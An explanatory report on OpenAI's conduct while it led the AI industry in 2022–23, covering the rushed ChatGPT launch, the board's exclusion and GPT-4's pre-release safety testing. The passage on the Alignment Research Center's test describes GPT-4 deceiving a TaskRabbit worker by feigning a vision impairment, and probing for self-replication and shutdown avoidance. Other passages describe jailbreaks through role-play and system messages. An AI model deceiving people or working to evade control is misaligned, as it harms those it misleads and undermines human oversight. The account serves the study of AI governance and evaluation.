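# OpenAI's conduct during its lead after ChatGPT's release

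## What it would mean for a leading lab to slow down

OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and led its industry for more than a year afterwards. Its products had far more users than any rival's, and from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, its best model also scored clearly higher than any other company's. By early 2024 competitors had caught up in capability.

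According to an old argument about races, companies cut corners on safety because a rival might get there first, so a company with no close rival should be able to test for longer and release later. OpenAI in 2023 is probably the nearest real example of such a company, so people who study AI governance are interested in its conduct as evidence of whether a lead makes companies more cautious.

### OpenAI in autumn 2022

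Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that they feared Google, which had recently bought the London lab DeepMind, would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and monopolise it. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI therefore began as a challenger to a company that its founders thought was ahead.

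A nonprofit could not raise enough money for the computing power that large models need. In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a company that could take investment but capped investors' returns. According to OpenAI (2019), first-round investors could earn at most 100 times their stake, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's duty to its Charter, a short statement of principles, came before their returns.

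On paper, then, the board could slow the company down at its investors' expense. The profit cap by itself hardly changed OpenAI's incentives, because the company was losing money, needed a great deal more of it, and was nowhere near paying out enough to reach the cap. An investor who had put in $10 million could take out $1 billion before the cap applied. Documents that Kahn saw projected 2022 revenue of just under $30 million, against $416 million for computing and data alone. They put the year's net loss at $544.5 million, but that figure equals the sum of the expense lines, so the true loss was presumably a little smaller.

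Most of that money came from Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019 and then another $2 billion that neither company disclosed at the time. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $10 billion more, in return for 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, then 49% until it had made $92 billion. Microsoft also ran the data centres on which OpenAI trained its models, and sold those models through its own cloud service. Some former employees told Kahn that the pressure to concentrate on language models grew after the first Microsoft investment. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that the partnership had created an expectation of useful products, but denied that safety had become less of a priority.

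This structure no longer exists. Since 28 October 2025, OpenAI has consisted of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, according to its page *Our structure*. In a letter explaining the plan to staff, published by OpenAI (2025), Altman wrote that the capped-profit design had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort". If so, OpenAI's situation in 2023 was roughly the one its structure had been designed for.

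OpenAI's main products in autumn 2022 were language models, programs that learn from a huge body of text to predict the next word and that developers then tune with human feedback to make the answers useful. OpenAI had introduced GPT-3 in 2020 and sold access to it through an API, an interface that lets other companies build the model into their own software. In early 2022 it trained GPT-3.5, and the original ChatGPT ran on a version of that model. When OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, it already had GPT-4, a much stronger model that had finished training in August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. Only a small circle of testers and partners could use GPT-4 at the time.

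### Two kinds of lead

A lab has a capability lead when its model clearly outperforms every rival's best available model. It has a commercial lead when it has far more users or revenue from AI products than any rival. OpenAI acquired these at different times, and the test scores in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) make the difference visible. The company set its own models against the best published result from any outside language model on seven standard tests (all figures are percentages, except that DROP uses a related accuracy score):

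| Test | GPT-3.5 | Best outside language model | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 70.0 | 70.7 | 86.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 85.5 | 84.2 | 95.3 |
| ARC (school science) | 85.2 | 85.2 | 96.3 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 81.6 | 85.1 | 87.5 |
| HumanEval (Python programming) | 48.1 | 26.2 | 67.0 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 64.1 | 70.8 | 80.9 |
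| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | 57.1 | 58.8 | 92.0 |

GPT-3.5 was ahead on two tests, level on one and behind on four. On this evidence, OpenAI had no capability lead in the model it was showing the public, although it had a large advantage in programming. GPT-4 was ahead on every test. The comparison is OpenAI's own, and GPT-4's score in the last row is somewhat inflated because its training included part of the GSM-8K training data. But its margins on most of the other tests are too wide for this to matter much.

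OpenAI's commercial lead came first. More than a million people tried ChatGPT within five days, though its underlying model was about as good as what Google had already described in print. The capability lead existed privately from some point after August 2022 and became public in March 2023. Even the private lead is uncertain, because Google had unreleased systems too, including LaMDA, a chatbot it had held back for fear of damage to its reputation. OpenAI could not know exactly how good the others were.

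A lab with a capability lead slows down by holding back a finished model or starting the next one later, while a lab with a commercial lead does so by limiting what it sells and to whom. Limiting sales is arguably harder, because customers can leave. Marc Warner, who runs the London AI company Faculty, told Kahn that general-purpose algorithms have historically not been defensible enough for one company to capture all the returns.

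### What the Charter promised

In its 2018 Charter, published more than four years before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI warned that "late-stage" work on AGI could become a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, the company said it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In 2019 OpenAI added that it would merge with such an organisation even if its investors got little or nothing.

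This stop-and-assist promise applies when another developer is ahead, and it places no matching duty on OpenAI when OpenAI leads. The Charter's passage on technical leadership gives a reason not to slow down, since it says the company "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI could also fairly argue that 2023 was too early for the clause to apply, given the words "late-stage". The Charter is good evidence that OpenAI considered racing dangerous, but it reveals little about what the company had committed to do about that danger while leading.

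In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 post, OpenAI came closest to promising that it would slow down while in the lead. The company wrote that it was becoming more cautious about creating and deploying models as they got closer to AGI. It also wrote that it would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the harms, including "accelerating an unsafe race", came to outweigh the benefits, but it gave no threshold or date for that change. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) did not include the stop-and-assist promise. Altman instead expected that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects on safety problems before going further.

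### Slack or hurry

One expectation is that a lead gives a lab slack. If the nearest rival is a year behind, the lab gives up little of its lead by testing for another three months, and it will do so if it believes its product could be dangerous. OpenAI expressed this expectation in its February 2023 post, which presented the profit cap and nonprofit control as ways to remove the incentive to race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some experimental support, since human players chose the faster, unsafe option more readily when they were behind. But players also responded to what their opponent had just done, so a reckless rival could still influence a player who was ahead. The game also let players act on their relative position, whereas a real lab is uncertain of its own.

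The other expectation is that the leader keeps hurrying. It may fear a rival that it believes, rightly or wrongly, to be close. Or it may want the market, in which case the size of its lead hardly matters, because being first with each product is valuable in itself. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that first-mover advantages can have this effect even if they aren't real, as long as the people in charge believe in them. The paper also argues that fierce competition should make companies invest in preventing many kinds of accident, since customers punish faulty products, but that companies neglect the risk of rare catastrophes.

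One disputed example comes from before ChatGPT's release. In 2022 OpenAI restricted access to DALL-E 2, its image generator, because it feared misuse. A former employee told Kahn that OpenAI reversed this as soon as its rivals Midjourney and Stability AI appeared. OpenAI said that it widened access only after careful testing had made it confident in its safeguards. Both accounts fit the dates, and the accusation comes from one anonymous person with a grievance, so it is suggestive at most.

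More recently, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that AI executives and researchers increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own. They were describing a field with several close competitors, so their views are weak evidence about a lab that has none.

Formal models do not settle whether a leading lab would slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), it can be an equilibrium for the leader to pause until safety or its rival catches up, but also for both firms to race forever. The disagreement is largely about where the pressure to race comes from. If it comes from the measured distance to rivals, it should have eased for OpenAI in 2023, but a lead should have made little difference if the pressure comes from the size of the prize and from not being able to see into other labs.

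### Four things to check

The training-to-release gap is the time between the end of a model's main training and its public release. A lab that uses its lead to be cautious should have a long gap, ideally one that grows as its models become more capable. The length of the gap depends on what counts as the end of training. Developers first train a model on text and then tune it with human feedback, which improves both its behavior and its usefulness. The gap includes this tuning, along with product engineering and any waiting for a good moment to launch. For GPT-4 the gap was about seven months, but that figure doesn't show how much of the time went to safety work.

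The time between a lab's frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) shows whether the lab is moving ahead with its next system. This measure comes closest to what advocates of a slowdown usually want, but it has the fewest data points because a lab produces a new frontier model only every year or two.

Counting product releases is easier, but the count means little without knowing how many people each release reaches. A feature open to a few hundred developers and a free service open to anyone with a browser each count as one release. OpenAI would object to the measure altogether. Its policy of iterative deployment is to release systems in steps so that the company and society learn from use, and Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told Kahn that shipping products was the only way to find out how people want to use and misuse them. On that view, many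 small releases are the cautious course. This is a reasonable argument for gradual exposure but a weaker defence of speed, because learning from each step takes time, and a company that followed the argument strictly would pause between steps to look at the results.

The last measure is whether the company completed the tests and approvals that its own safety rules required before each release, even when they threatened a launch date. This is the most direct of the four measures, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to apply because safety reviews leave few public traces.

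### Restraint and constraint

With all but the last of these measures, outsiders cannot tell whether a lab is holding back on purpose or is unable to go faster.

OpenAI's release of GPT-4 shows how easily a shortage of capacity can be mistaken for a careful, staged release. Paying subscribers got the model with a cap on use, and developers had to join a waiting list. In its launch post, *GPT-4*, OpenAI explained the cap by saying it expected to be "severely capacity constrained". In May 2025 Altman was still telling staff that OpenAI had to limit use and run its systems slowly because it could not supply nearly as much AI as people wanted.

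The time between models has the same problem. By its own account, OpenAI spent two of the almost three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4 rebuilding its training software and designing a supercomputer with Microsoft, so the gap alone is not evidence of patience. It trained GPT-3.5 as a "test run" of the new system, and found and fixed bugs. It then described the GPT-4 run as unprecedentedly stable, "for us at least", which implies that earlier large runs had gone less smoothly. Companies announce the runs that work, so if a failed run delays a lab by six months, outsiders see only a longer wait. Outsiders also cannot estimate from the published record how much computing power a lab had to spare. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, its hardware and the computation used to train it, citing competition and safety.

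A lab can even delay a release simply because it doubts the product. OpenAI shelved ChatGPT for part of 2022, and its president, Greg Brockman, told Kahn this was because test users did not know what to talk to it about.

A delayed release does not by itself show restraint, because the lab may have lacked a working model or the chips to serve it. The strongest evidence would be that a lab had both and still waited, for a reason it recorded at the time. A reason published afterwards is weaker evidence, particularly in a document that accompanies the launch. Evidence about safety reviews is less ambiguous, because a shortage of chips does not force a lab to skip tests. However, that evidence comes from internal documents and the accounts of board and team members, some of whom later fell out with OpenAI.

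## November 2022: why ChatGPT was released early

Public knowledge of OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT comes from interviews, many of them anonymous, and from testimony by two former directors in a 2026 trial. The participants mostly agree on the events but differ on why OpenAI was in a hurry.

### A chatbot waiting for GPT-4

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, an OpenAI project from December 2021 that could search the internet and write answers. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), the team combined WebGPT's conversational format with a model similar to GPT-3.5 and called the result "Chat with GPT-3.5". Kahn reported that the team also thought a chatbot would suit tuning with human feedback, because dialogue provides constant feedback.

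Reuters reported in June 2026 (republished by Inside Retail), citing four unnamed people, that by 2022 some OpenAI employees were building a "super-assistant" on the company's advanced models of the time. Co-founder John Schulman was separately working on a chat interface. The same people said officials had at one point considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023.

A much earlier account fits this. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, wrote on 3 February 2023 that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 early that year, along with a few chatbots for people to try it. *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reprints the whole column. Roose's sources, also unnamed, were three people with knowledge of the company's workings. They spoke before GPT-4 was released, so they could not have fitted their story to its actual launch date.

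Few people at OpenAI thought much of the chatbot. After the lukewarm response from testers, the company tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but Kahn reported that it lacked the right data to train them. Brockman told Forbes, as quoted by Willison (2025), that nobody inside the company had found the chatbot really useful. Meta's attempts were discouraging too. BlenderBot had flopped, and Meta had just withdrawn Galactica, a model that generated false research, three days after releasing it. OpenAI had also shown a chatbot at Microsoft's developer conference earlier in the year, and hardly anyone had noticed.

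### The rumour and the two-week order

In mid-November, according to the people who spoke to Reuters, Altman heard a rumour that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to produce one as fast as they could. One of Reuters' sources, quoted in the article that Inside Retail carried, described the change as sudden: "we got to ship this in two weeks".

Anthropic was then a startup of roughly 50 people. Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research, had founded it in early 2021 with colleagues who left with him, and many OpenAI employees took their departure as a rebuke of Altman's approach. This history may help explain why OpenAI took a rumour about such a small company so seriously. OpenAI already knew that Google, which had far more money and computing power, had a capable chatbot in LaMDA. But Google was visibly reluctant to release it, whereas nobody at OpenAI could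 be sure what Anthropic would do.

Roose had told much the same story in 2023, in a column that Picciano reprinted, but without naming a rival. He wrote that some executives worried that other companies would upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was out. They also thought that releasing an older model could bring in feedback to improve the new one. An executive told employees about the two-week deadline, which confused some of them because they had spent the year working towards GPT-4. Roose put the launch thirteen days after the announcement, which would date the announcement to 17 November.

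The journalist Karen Hao has twice identified the rival as Anthropic, first in a November 2023 article in The Atlantic, written with Charlie Warzel, and then in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). The article drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*. Hao's book adds that Anthropic was not planning an imminent release.

Roose, Hao and Reuters have reported on the early release over more than three years. All three rely on unnamed people for the motive, and some of those people may have spoken to more than one reporter. OpenAI declined to comment for Roose's column. All three report that OpenAI set the date out of fear of a competitor, and nobody with first-hand knowledge seems to have denied this on the record. The deadline itself is much better established, because named employees have described it.

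### Schulman's decision

Liam Fedus and Christina Kim, two OpenAI researchers, told The Verge that staff had argued about the timing. One argument for waiting was that the chatbot could be built on GPT-4, a better model already in development. Some staff also wanted a more polished product because they had watched other companies' unfinished bots fail. Schulman cast the deciding vote for an early release. Altman agreed, and both thought it important to get AI into people's hands quickly. With two weeks of November left, Schulman decided to launch on the last day of the month, and the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans.

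Reuters' sources credited Altman with the order, while Fedus and Kim credited Schulman with the decision. Both accounts can be right, since Altman may have demanded a chatbot within two weeks and Schulman, who had one nearly ready, may have decided which product to release and when. Schulman did not respond to Reuters, so his view of the rumour is missing. The people who spoke to The Verge worked for OpenAI at the time and had an obvious reason not to describe their company's most famous product as a reaction to a rival, but they did not dispute that it was one. The Verge's article mentions the New York Times' report about competitors next to their account of the vote.

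OpenAI said it wanted to learn from use. Fedus told Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that deploying a model, getting feedback and refining it would produce the most capable and best-behaved technology. This is a decent reason to release a GPT-3.5 chatbot before GPT-4, because the public would meet a weaker model first and OpenAI would see how people abused it. But it doesn't explain the two weeks, since a release in mid-January would have taught the company the same things and left more time for testing. The learning argument and the rumour are probably both true, with the first explaining why OpenAI was willing to release the chatbot and the second explaining the date.

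There are other explanations for the early release. According to Willison, Forbes reported that OpenAI revived the chatbot because its specialised alternatives had failed to catch on internally and because tools such as Stable Diffusion, another company's image generator, had set off a boom in AI products. This explanation also involves competition, though of a more general kind. Kahn raised the possibility that OpenAI wanted publicity while it was raising money, but the company called the timing a coincidence. The fundraising theory is unconvincing because hardly any staff expected the chatbot to be popular enough for investors to notice.

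### Why it looked low-risk

OpenAI's staff judged the risk by comparing ChatGPT with what the company already sold. Jan Leike, who then led the team working on making models do what their users want, told Heaven that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. ChatGPT and InstructGPT, which OpenAI had released in January 2022, were tuned versions of the same language model. For ChatGPT, the team added conversational data and changed the tuning a little. Schulman said the two models did not differ much in raw ability on standard benchmarks.

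Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said the team knew how GPT-3.5 behaved in public and considered it safe enough. Tuning on human preferences had taught ChatGPT to refuse many inappropriate requests. Testers found unwanted outputs, but GPT-3.5 produced all of the same kinds. The team reasoned that releasing a product no worse than the old one on any count would add little risk. Schulman's biggest worry was that the model made things up, and before launch the team confirmed that ChatGPT seemed somewhat more factual and safer than other models, "according to our limited evaluations". Heaven reported that the team made no preparations for the release beyond those for earlier models, because it thought its existing standard was high enough.

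OpenAI tested ChatGPT before releasing it, but the testing was rushed. Kim told The Verge that the team had built much of the system by mid-November but nobody had tested its security vulnerabilities, so the two weeks before launch went largely into red-teaming. Leike said that outside groups also took part and that "everybody at OpenAI" sat down and tried to break the model. He can't have meant this literally, because The Atlantic reported, in a passage quoted by Willison (2023), that many employees who weren't directly involved, some of them in safety roles, didn't realise the launch had happened. Some of them may have tested the model without knowing its release date. Either way, the launch process did not alert everyone working on safety.

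OpenAI also gave ChatGPT more freedom on politics, sex and religion. Some executives, including Altman, had found the company's safeguards on DALL-E 2 heavy-handed and paternalistic, according to Roose's column in Picciano.

I think the comparison with GPT-3.5 was sound for the question it addressed, and ChatGPT probably offered little that a determined developer could not already get through the API.

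The weak point of the early release was ChatGPT's reach, because it was free and people could use it without building anything. Agarwal said after the launch that its popularity had made many known problems critical. Users quickly found prompts that got around its refusals.

Comparing two models' outputs also leaves out how a release affects other companies. None of the four people who spoke to Heaven mentioned considering whether a public chatbot would push competitors to hurry.

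### The bets and the outcome

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November as a "low-key research preview", and Altman's announcement called it an early demo. Before the launch, the team shared a prototype with about 50 friends and relatives. Nick Turley, who later became ChatGPT's head of product, emailed them all every day. Fedus told The Verge that roughly 10% of them used the prototype daily. Two startup founders talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day, which the team only later took as a sign that the product would last.

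Employees placed bets on the number of users. One told The Atlantic, as Willison quoted, that the highest guess for the first week was 100,000. The Verge gave a slightly different account, in which most people in a poll on the company's internal chat guessed between 10,000 and 50,000, and others called a suggestion of a million wildly optimistic. More than a million people signed up within five days. If most guesses were in The Verge's range, the typical guess was too low by a factor of at least 20.

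Altman said in January 2023 that he had expected ChatGPT to get about a tenth of the attention it received. When Brockman tweeted in December 2022 that ChatGPT had reached two million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet, according to two people who saw the exchange and spoke to Roose for the column in Picciano. Two other people said that Altman feared the hype would provoke a regulatory backlash or inflate expectations of future releases.

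These forecasts limit what the decision can show about how a company behaves in the lead. OpenAI had no commercial lead to defend in November 2022, and it did not expect this product to create one or to start a race for a market. It thought it was releasing a demo that might spare it the embarrassment of Anthropic releasing first. Giving in to racing pressure seemed to have almost no downside, because the model was old and the staff expected few users. If employees had foreseen a million users in five days, some would have objected to the date. Turley told The Verge that he would certainly not have wanted to ship just before a holiday week.

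OpenAI had a private advantage in GPT-4, which was far stronger than any model its rivals had published. OpenAI could not be certain that Anthropic had nothing as good, and the rumour still changed its plans within days. This counts against the idea that a lead makes a lab calm, at least when the lab does not know what its rivals have. However, OpenAI responded by hurrying the release of a weaker chatbot, and it held GPT-4 back until March.

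### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

The rumour was partly accurate, because Anthropic did have a chatbot. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research instead of deploying it publicly. The post gives this decision as an example of a wider policy of not speeding up progress in AI capabilities.

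Amodei gave more of his reasoning in later interviews. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, the company had just finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, and the team was in awe of it. Amodei understood that releasing it could bring fame and fortune, but he chose further internal testing because he wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. On a podcast in February 2026, Amodei again said he had feared an arms race that would leave too little time to build the systems safely, NDTV reported.

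All of these explanations date from after ChatGPT's success, and they flatter Anthropic, which sells itself as the cautious lab. A startup of 50 people may also have had ordinary reasons to wait, such as the cost of running a free service. Still, Anthropic had a working chatbot for months when no comparable public product existed, and did not release it. That fact is more persuasive than the explanations. It is one of the few cases in this history where a developer had a model ready and waited.

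Perrigo estimated that waiting probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei said on the podcast that the company probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. Nobody can check either claim, since an unknown company might not have had the same luck with a similar product. ChatGPT's popularity astonished the people who built it, so Anthropic could hardly have known in the summer of 2022 how much it was giving up.

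Amodei estimated that "probably the world gained a few months" from the delay. On Perrigo's dates, the delay could have gained about three months, or perhaps half a year if Claude was fit for release in the spring. It would have gained that time only if launching Claude would have set off the same frenzy. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut", which seems a fair description.

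Amodei compared his position to the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle from game theory in which two prisoners can each betray the other or stay silent. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. The comparison doesn't quite fit what OpenAI reportedly did. In a prisoner's dilemma, learning that the other player intends to stay silent gives you no reason to stay silent too. But OpenAI had been content to wait until March as long as it thought nobody else was about to release a chatbot. If the anonymous accounts are right, it abandoned that plan because it mistakenly believed Anthropic was about to release one. Better information might have been enough to prevent the rush.

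OpenAI seems to have heard that Anthropic had a chatbot but not that Anthropic had decided to hold it back, at the time when knowing this would have been most useful. Announcing the decision publicly would have drawn attention to a powerful chatbot. A private assurance between the two companies would have avoided this, but given how their founders had parted, it's not obvious that either would have believed the other.

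Anthropic's caution also had a limit that depended on its rivals. The company wrote in March 2023 that it had begun deploying Claude once the best public systems had come closer to it, which does not mean they had caught up. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* complained that Claude appeared to be better than anything public when it came out. The commenter thought OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs that claimed to care most about safety, were speeding up AI through "local races" with each other. This is one person's view, but the reporting on November 2022 supports it better than the commenter could have known at the time.

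### What the board knew

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the formal power to slow the company down, but at least two of its members say nobody consulted it about ChatGPT. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University who was a director from 2021 to 2023, told a podcast in May 2024, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

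She repeated it under oath two years later, in the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In a video deposition shown to jurors, she testified that the directors had learned of the launch from social media, not from the company's leadership. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) quoted her as saying that she was used to the board not being informed about things. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified the same day that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported.

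Neither witness is neutral. Toner voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, and Zilis is the mother of four of Musk's children and works for his company Neuralink. Gold (2026) reported in *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness* that Zilis was at first a co-plaintiff in the lawsuit and had passed information between Musk and OpenAI's leaders for years. But the two women had different reasons to dislike Altman, and Toner's account did not change between the podcast and the deposition. They also agree on a specific fact that OpenAI could easily contradict with an email or minutes.

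OpenAI did not respond when Hetzner asked for comment in 2024. At the trial, it denied Musk's claims in general and argued that he had sued because he could not get full control of the company. The jury rejected his lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict does not establish whether Altman told the board about ChatGPT.

The low expectations are a partial defence of Altman. Few companies ask their directors to approve a demo that staff expect to attract 50,000 people, and the underlying model had been on sale for months. A director could reasonably reply that this was not a routine demo. If the reporting about the rumour is right, management had dropped its release plan in response to a competitor, and OpenAI's Charter had warned about that kind of pressure. Directors whose job was to put the Charter ahead of investors' returns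 would have wanted to know beforehand, however few users management expected.

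## August 2022 to March 2023: the seven months before GPT-4's release

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it launched ChatGPT, and released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. For those seven months the company had a much stronger language model than any its rivals had described, but offered the public a weaker one. Of everything OpenAI did around the time of its lead, this wait looks most like the caution a lead is supposed to allow.

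Microsoft let some users in India, and then users of its Bing search engine, try early versions of GPT-4 before its release. Only the main stage of training had finished in August 2022, and tuning with human feedback continued afterwards. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had been working on both GPT-4 and its deployment plan since early August.

### What the outside experts found

OpenAI started recruiting outside experts that same month. It eventually worked with more than 50 of them, from fields such as disinformation, chemistry, nuclear risk, computer security, law and healthcare. They tried to make early versions of GPT-4 misbehave, and after OpenAI added safeguards, testers tried again.

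The testers researched a set of questions about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, using both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the work, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. This was among the more worrying results because it could help people without scientific training. But GPT-4 was often vague and made mistakes that would have held up an attacker, especially in long step-by-step instructions. The testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. Security specialists found that it could explain weaknesses in short pieces of code but was poor at writing attacks that exploited them.

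One tester connected GPT-4 to other tools, including a search engine for scientific papers, a database of molecules and a program that checks whether a supplier sells a given chemical. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the system found similar compounds that anyone could try to buy. The tester ordered one, and it arrived at their home even though the supplier required a university or laboratory address. OpenAI could not establish why. The drug was harmless in this test, but the same steps would work with a dangerous starting compound.

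OpenAI acknowledged that the weapons testers measured what the model could do and did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to misuse it. Most testers in the exercise were highly educated people with ties to English-speaking, Western countries, and OpenAI thought this had probably influenced which risks they looked for.

### The Alignment Research Center's test

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI under human control, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. ARC put the model inside a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate tasks to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, running on a cloud service with a small amount of money and an account for a language model, could earn more money, set up further copies and become harder to stop.

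ARC broke the problem into tasks, such as carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding traces on the current one. In the best-known example, GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and the worker asked whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

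Despite this success, ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. But ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the task), which might have improved its performance. ARC also never had the version that OpenAI released, which could take in more text at once and sometimes solved problems better. According to OpenAI, shortcomings in these areas were among the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the risk.

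OpenAI released GPT-4 without waiting for either. It did its own adversarial testing of the launch version on 10 March, four days before the release, though it had tested several similar versions earlier. I would guess the missing ARC tests would not have changed the decision, because the earlier versions had failed at ARC's tasks. But no rival had a comparable model on the market, so OpenAI could have waited for the tests, which would presumably have taken weeks or a few months.

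ARC said the testing so far was "insufficient for many reasons", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up*. Aviv Ovadya, another tester, concluded that red-teaming alone was not enough. He proposed that companies also work out how a model might damage a particular institution, and then help build defences using the same model.

The Federation found that OpenAI's preparations matched much of the voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. But the guidance set no level of acceptable risk, so OpenAI decided for itself when it had tested enough, and no outside body could have ordered it to wait longer.

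### From GPT-4-early to GPT-4-launch

The system card describes GPT-4-early, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions with minimal safeguards, and GPT-4-launch, which had the full set of safeguards. When testers asked where to buy an unlicensed gun or how to launder money undetected, GPT-4-early answered and GPT-4-launch refused. OpenAI said it had picked such examples to illustrate the risks, so they don't show how often either version misbehaved.

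Most of the change came from tuning with human feedback. Contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's outputs from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its predictions as the reward in further training. After this tuning, GPT-4 still produced some harmful answers, and it refused some innocent requests.

To correct this, OpenAI used GPT-4 as a grader. The grader used a written rubric to sort each answer into a category, such as a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe reply. OpenAI then rewarded the model being trained for refusing requests that OpenAI knew to be harmful and for answering requests that OpenAI knew to be safe.

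OpenAI published these results:

| Measure | GPT-4 at launch | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responding to requests for disallowed content | 82% less often | GPT-3.5 |
| Handling sensitive requests, such as medical advice, as policy requires | 29% more often | GPT-3.5 |
| Toxic text when completing 100,000 sentence fragments | 0.73% of outputs | 6.48% for GPT-3.5 |
| Avoiding false statements about the world | 19 percentage points better | latest GPT-3.5 |
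| Avoiding invented details when told to use only a supplied text | 29 percentage points better | latest GPT-3.5 |
| TruthfulQA, a test of adversarial questions | about 60% correct | about 30% for an earlier version |
| Human judges preferring its answers to real users' prompts | 70.2% of prompts | GPT-3.5 |

These are large improvements, but all except the TruthfulQA figure compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model. They therefore combine the effect of the seven months' work with the effect of starting from a better model, so the headline figure of 82% does not show how much safer GPT-4 became between August and March. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which gives a better idea of that change, roughly doubled.

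Users could also easily get around the safeguards with prompts that asked GPT-4 to play a character with opposite views. One of the most effective methods was to use a system message, the standing instruction that a developer gives the model. OpenAI described its mitigations as limited and, in some cases, brittle.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the untuned and tuned versions of GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. The company therefore had most of GPT-4's test-taking ability in August 2022. But even the expert testers found the untuned model hard to use, so OpenAI would have needed some months of tuning before it could sell GPT-4.

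### The acceleration forecasts

Section 2.12 of the GPT-4 system card, "Acceleration", is the most direct evidence of how OpenAI weighed its release's effect on a race between AI developers. OpenAI was worried that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring forward powerful AI. It called this "acceleration risk" and, in a footnote, quoted its Charter's stop-and-assist promise. It wrote that this risk was "one of the reasons" it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before launching GPT-4.

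OpenAI also recruited forecasters to study the risk. It chose them for their records in forecasting competitions, a reasonable criterion since hardly anyone had experience predicting AI races. The forecasters predicted how concrete indicators of acceleration would change if OpenAI altered the release, for example by changing the date, the publicity or the way it sold the model.

Forecasters recruited by OpenAI predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration. The two that OpenAI named were delaying GPT-4 by a further six months and publicising it more quietly than GPT-3.

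OpenAI published very little else about the forecasts. It did not disclose how many people took part, which indicators they used, how large the predicted reductions were or when they made their predictions. Without the date, it is hard to tell how relevant the advice still was by March. Forecasters working in the autumn of 2022 could not have known how strongly other companies would react to ChatGPT, while those working in February 2023 would have known that a race had begun and still thought that another six months would help.

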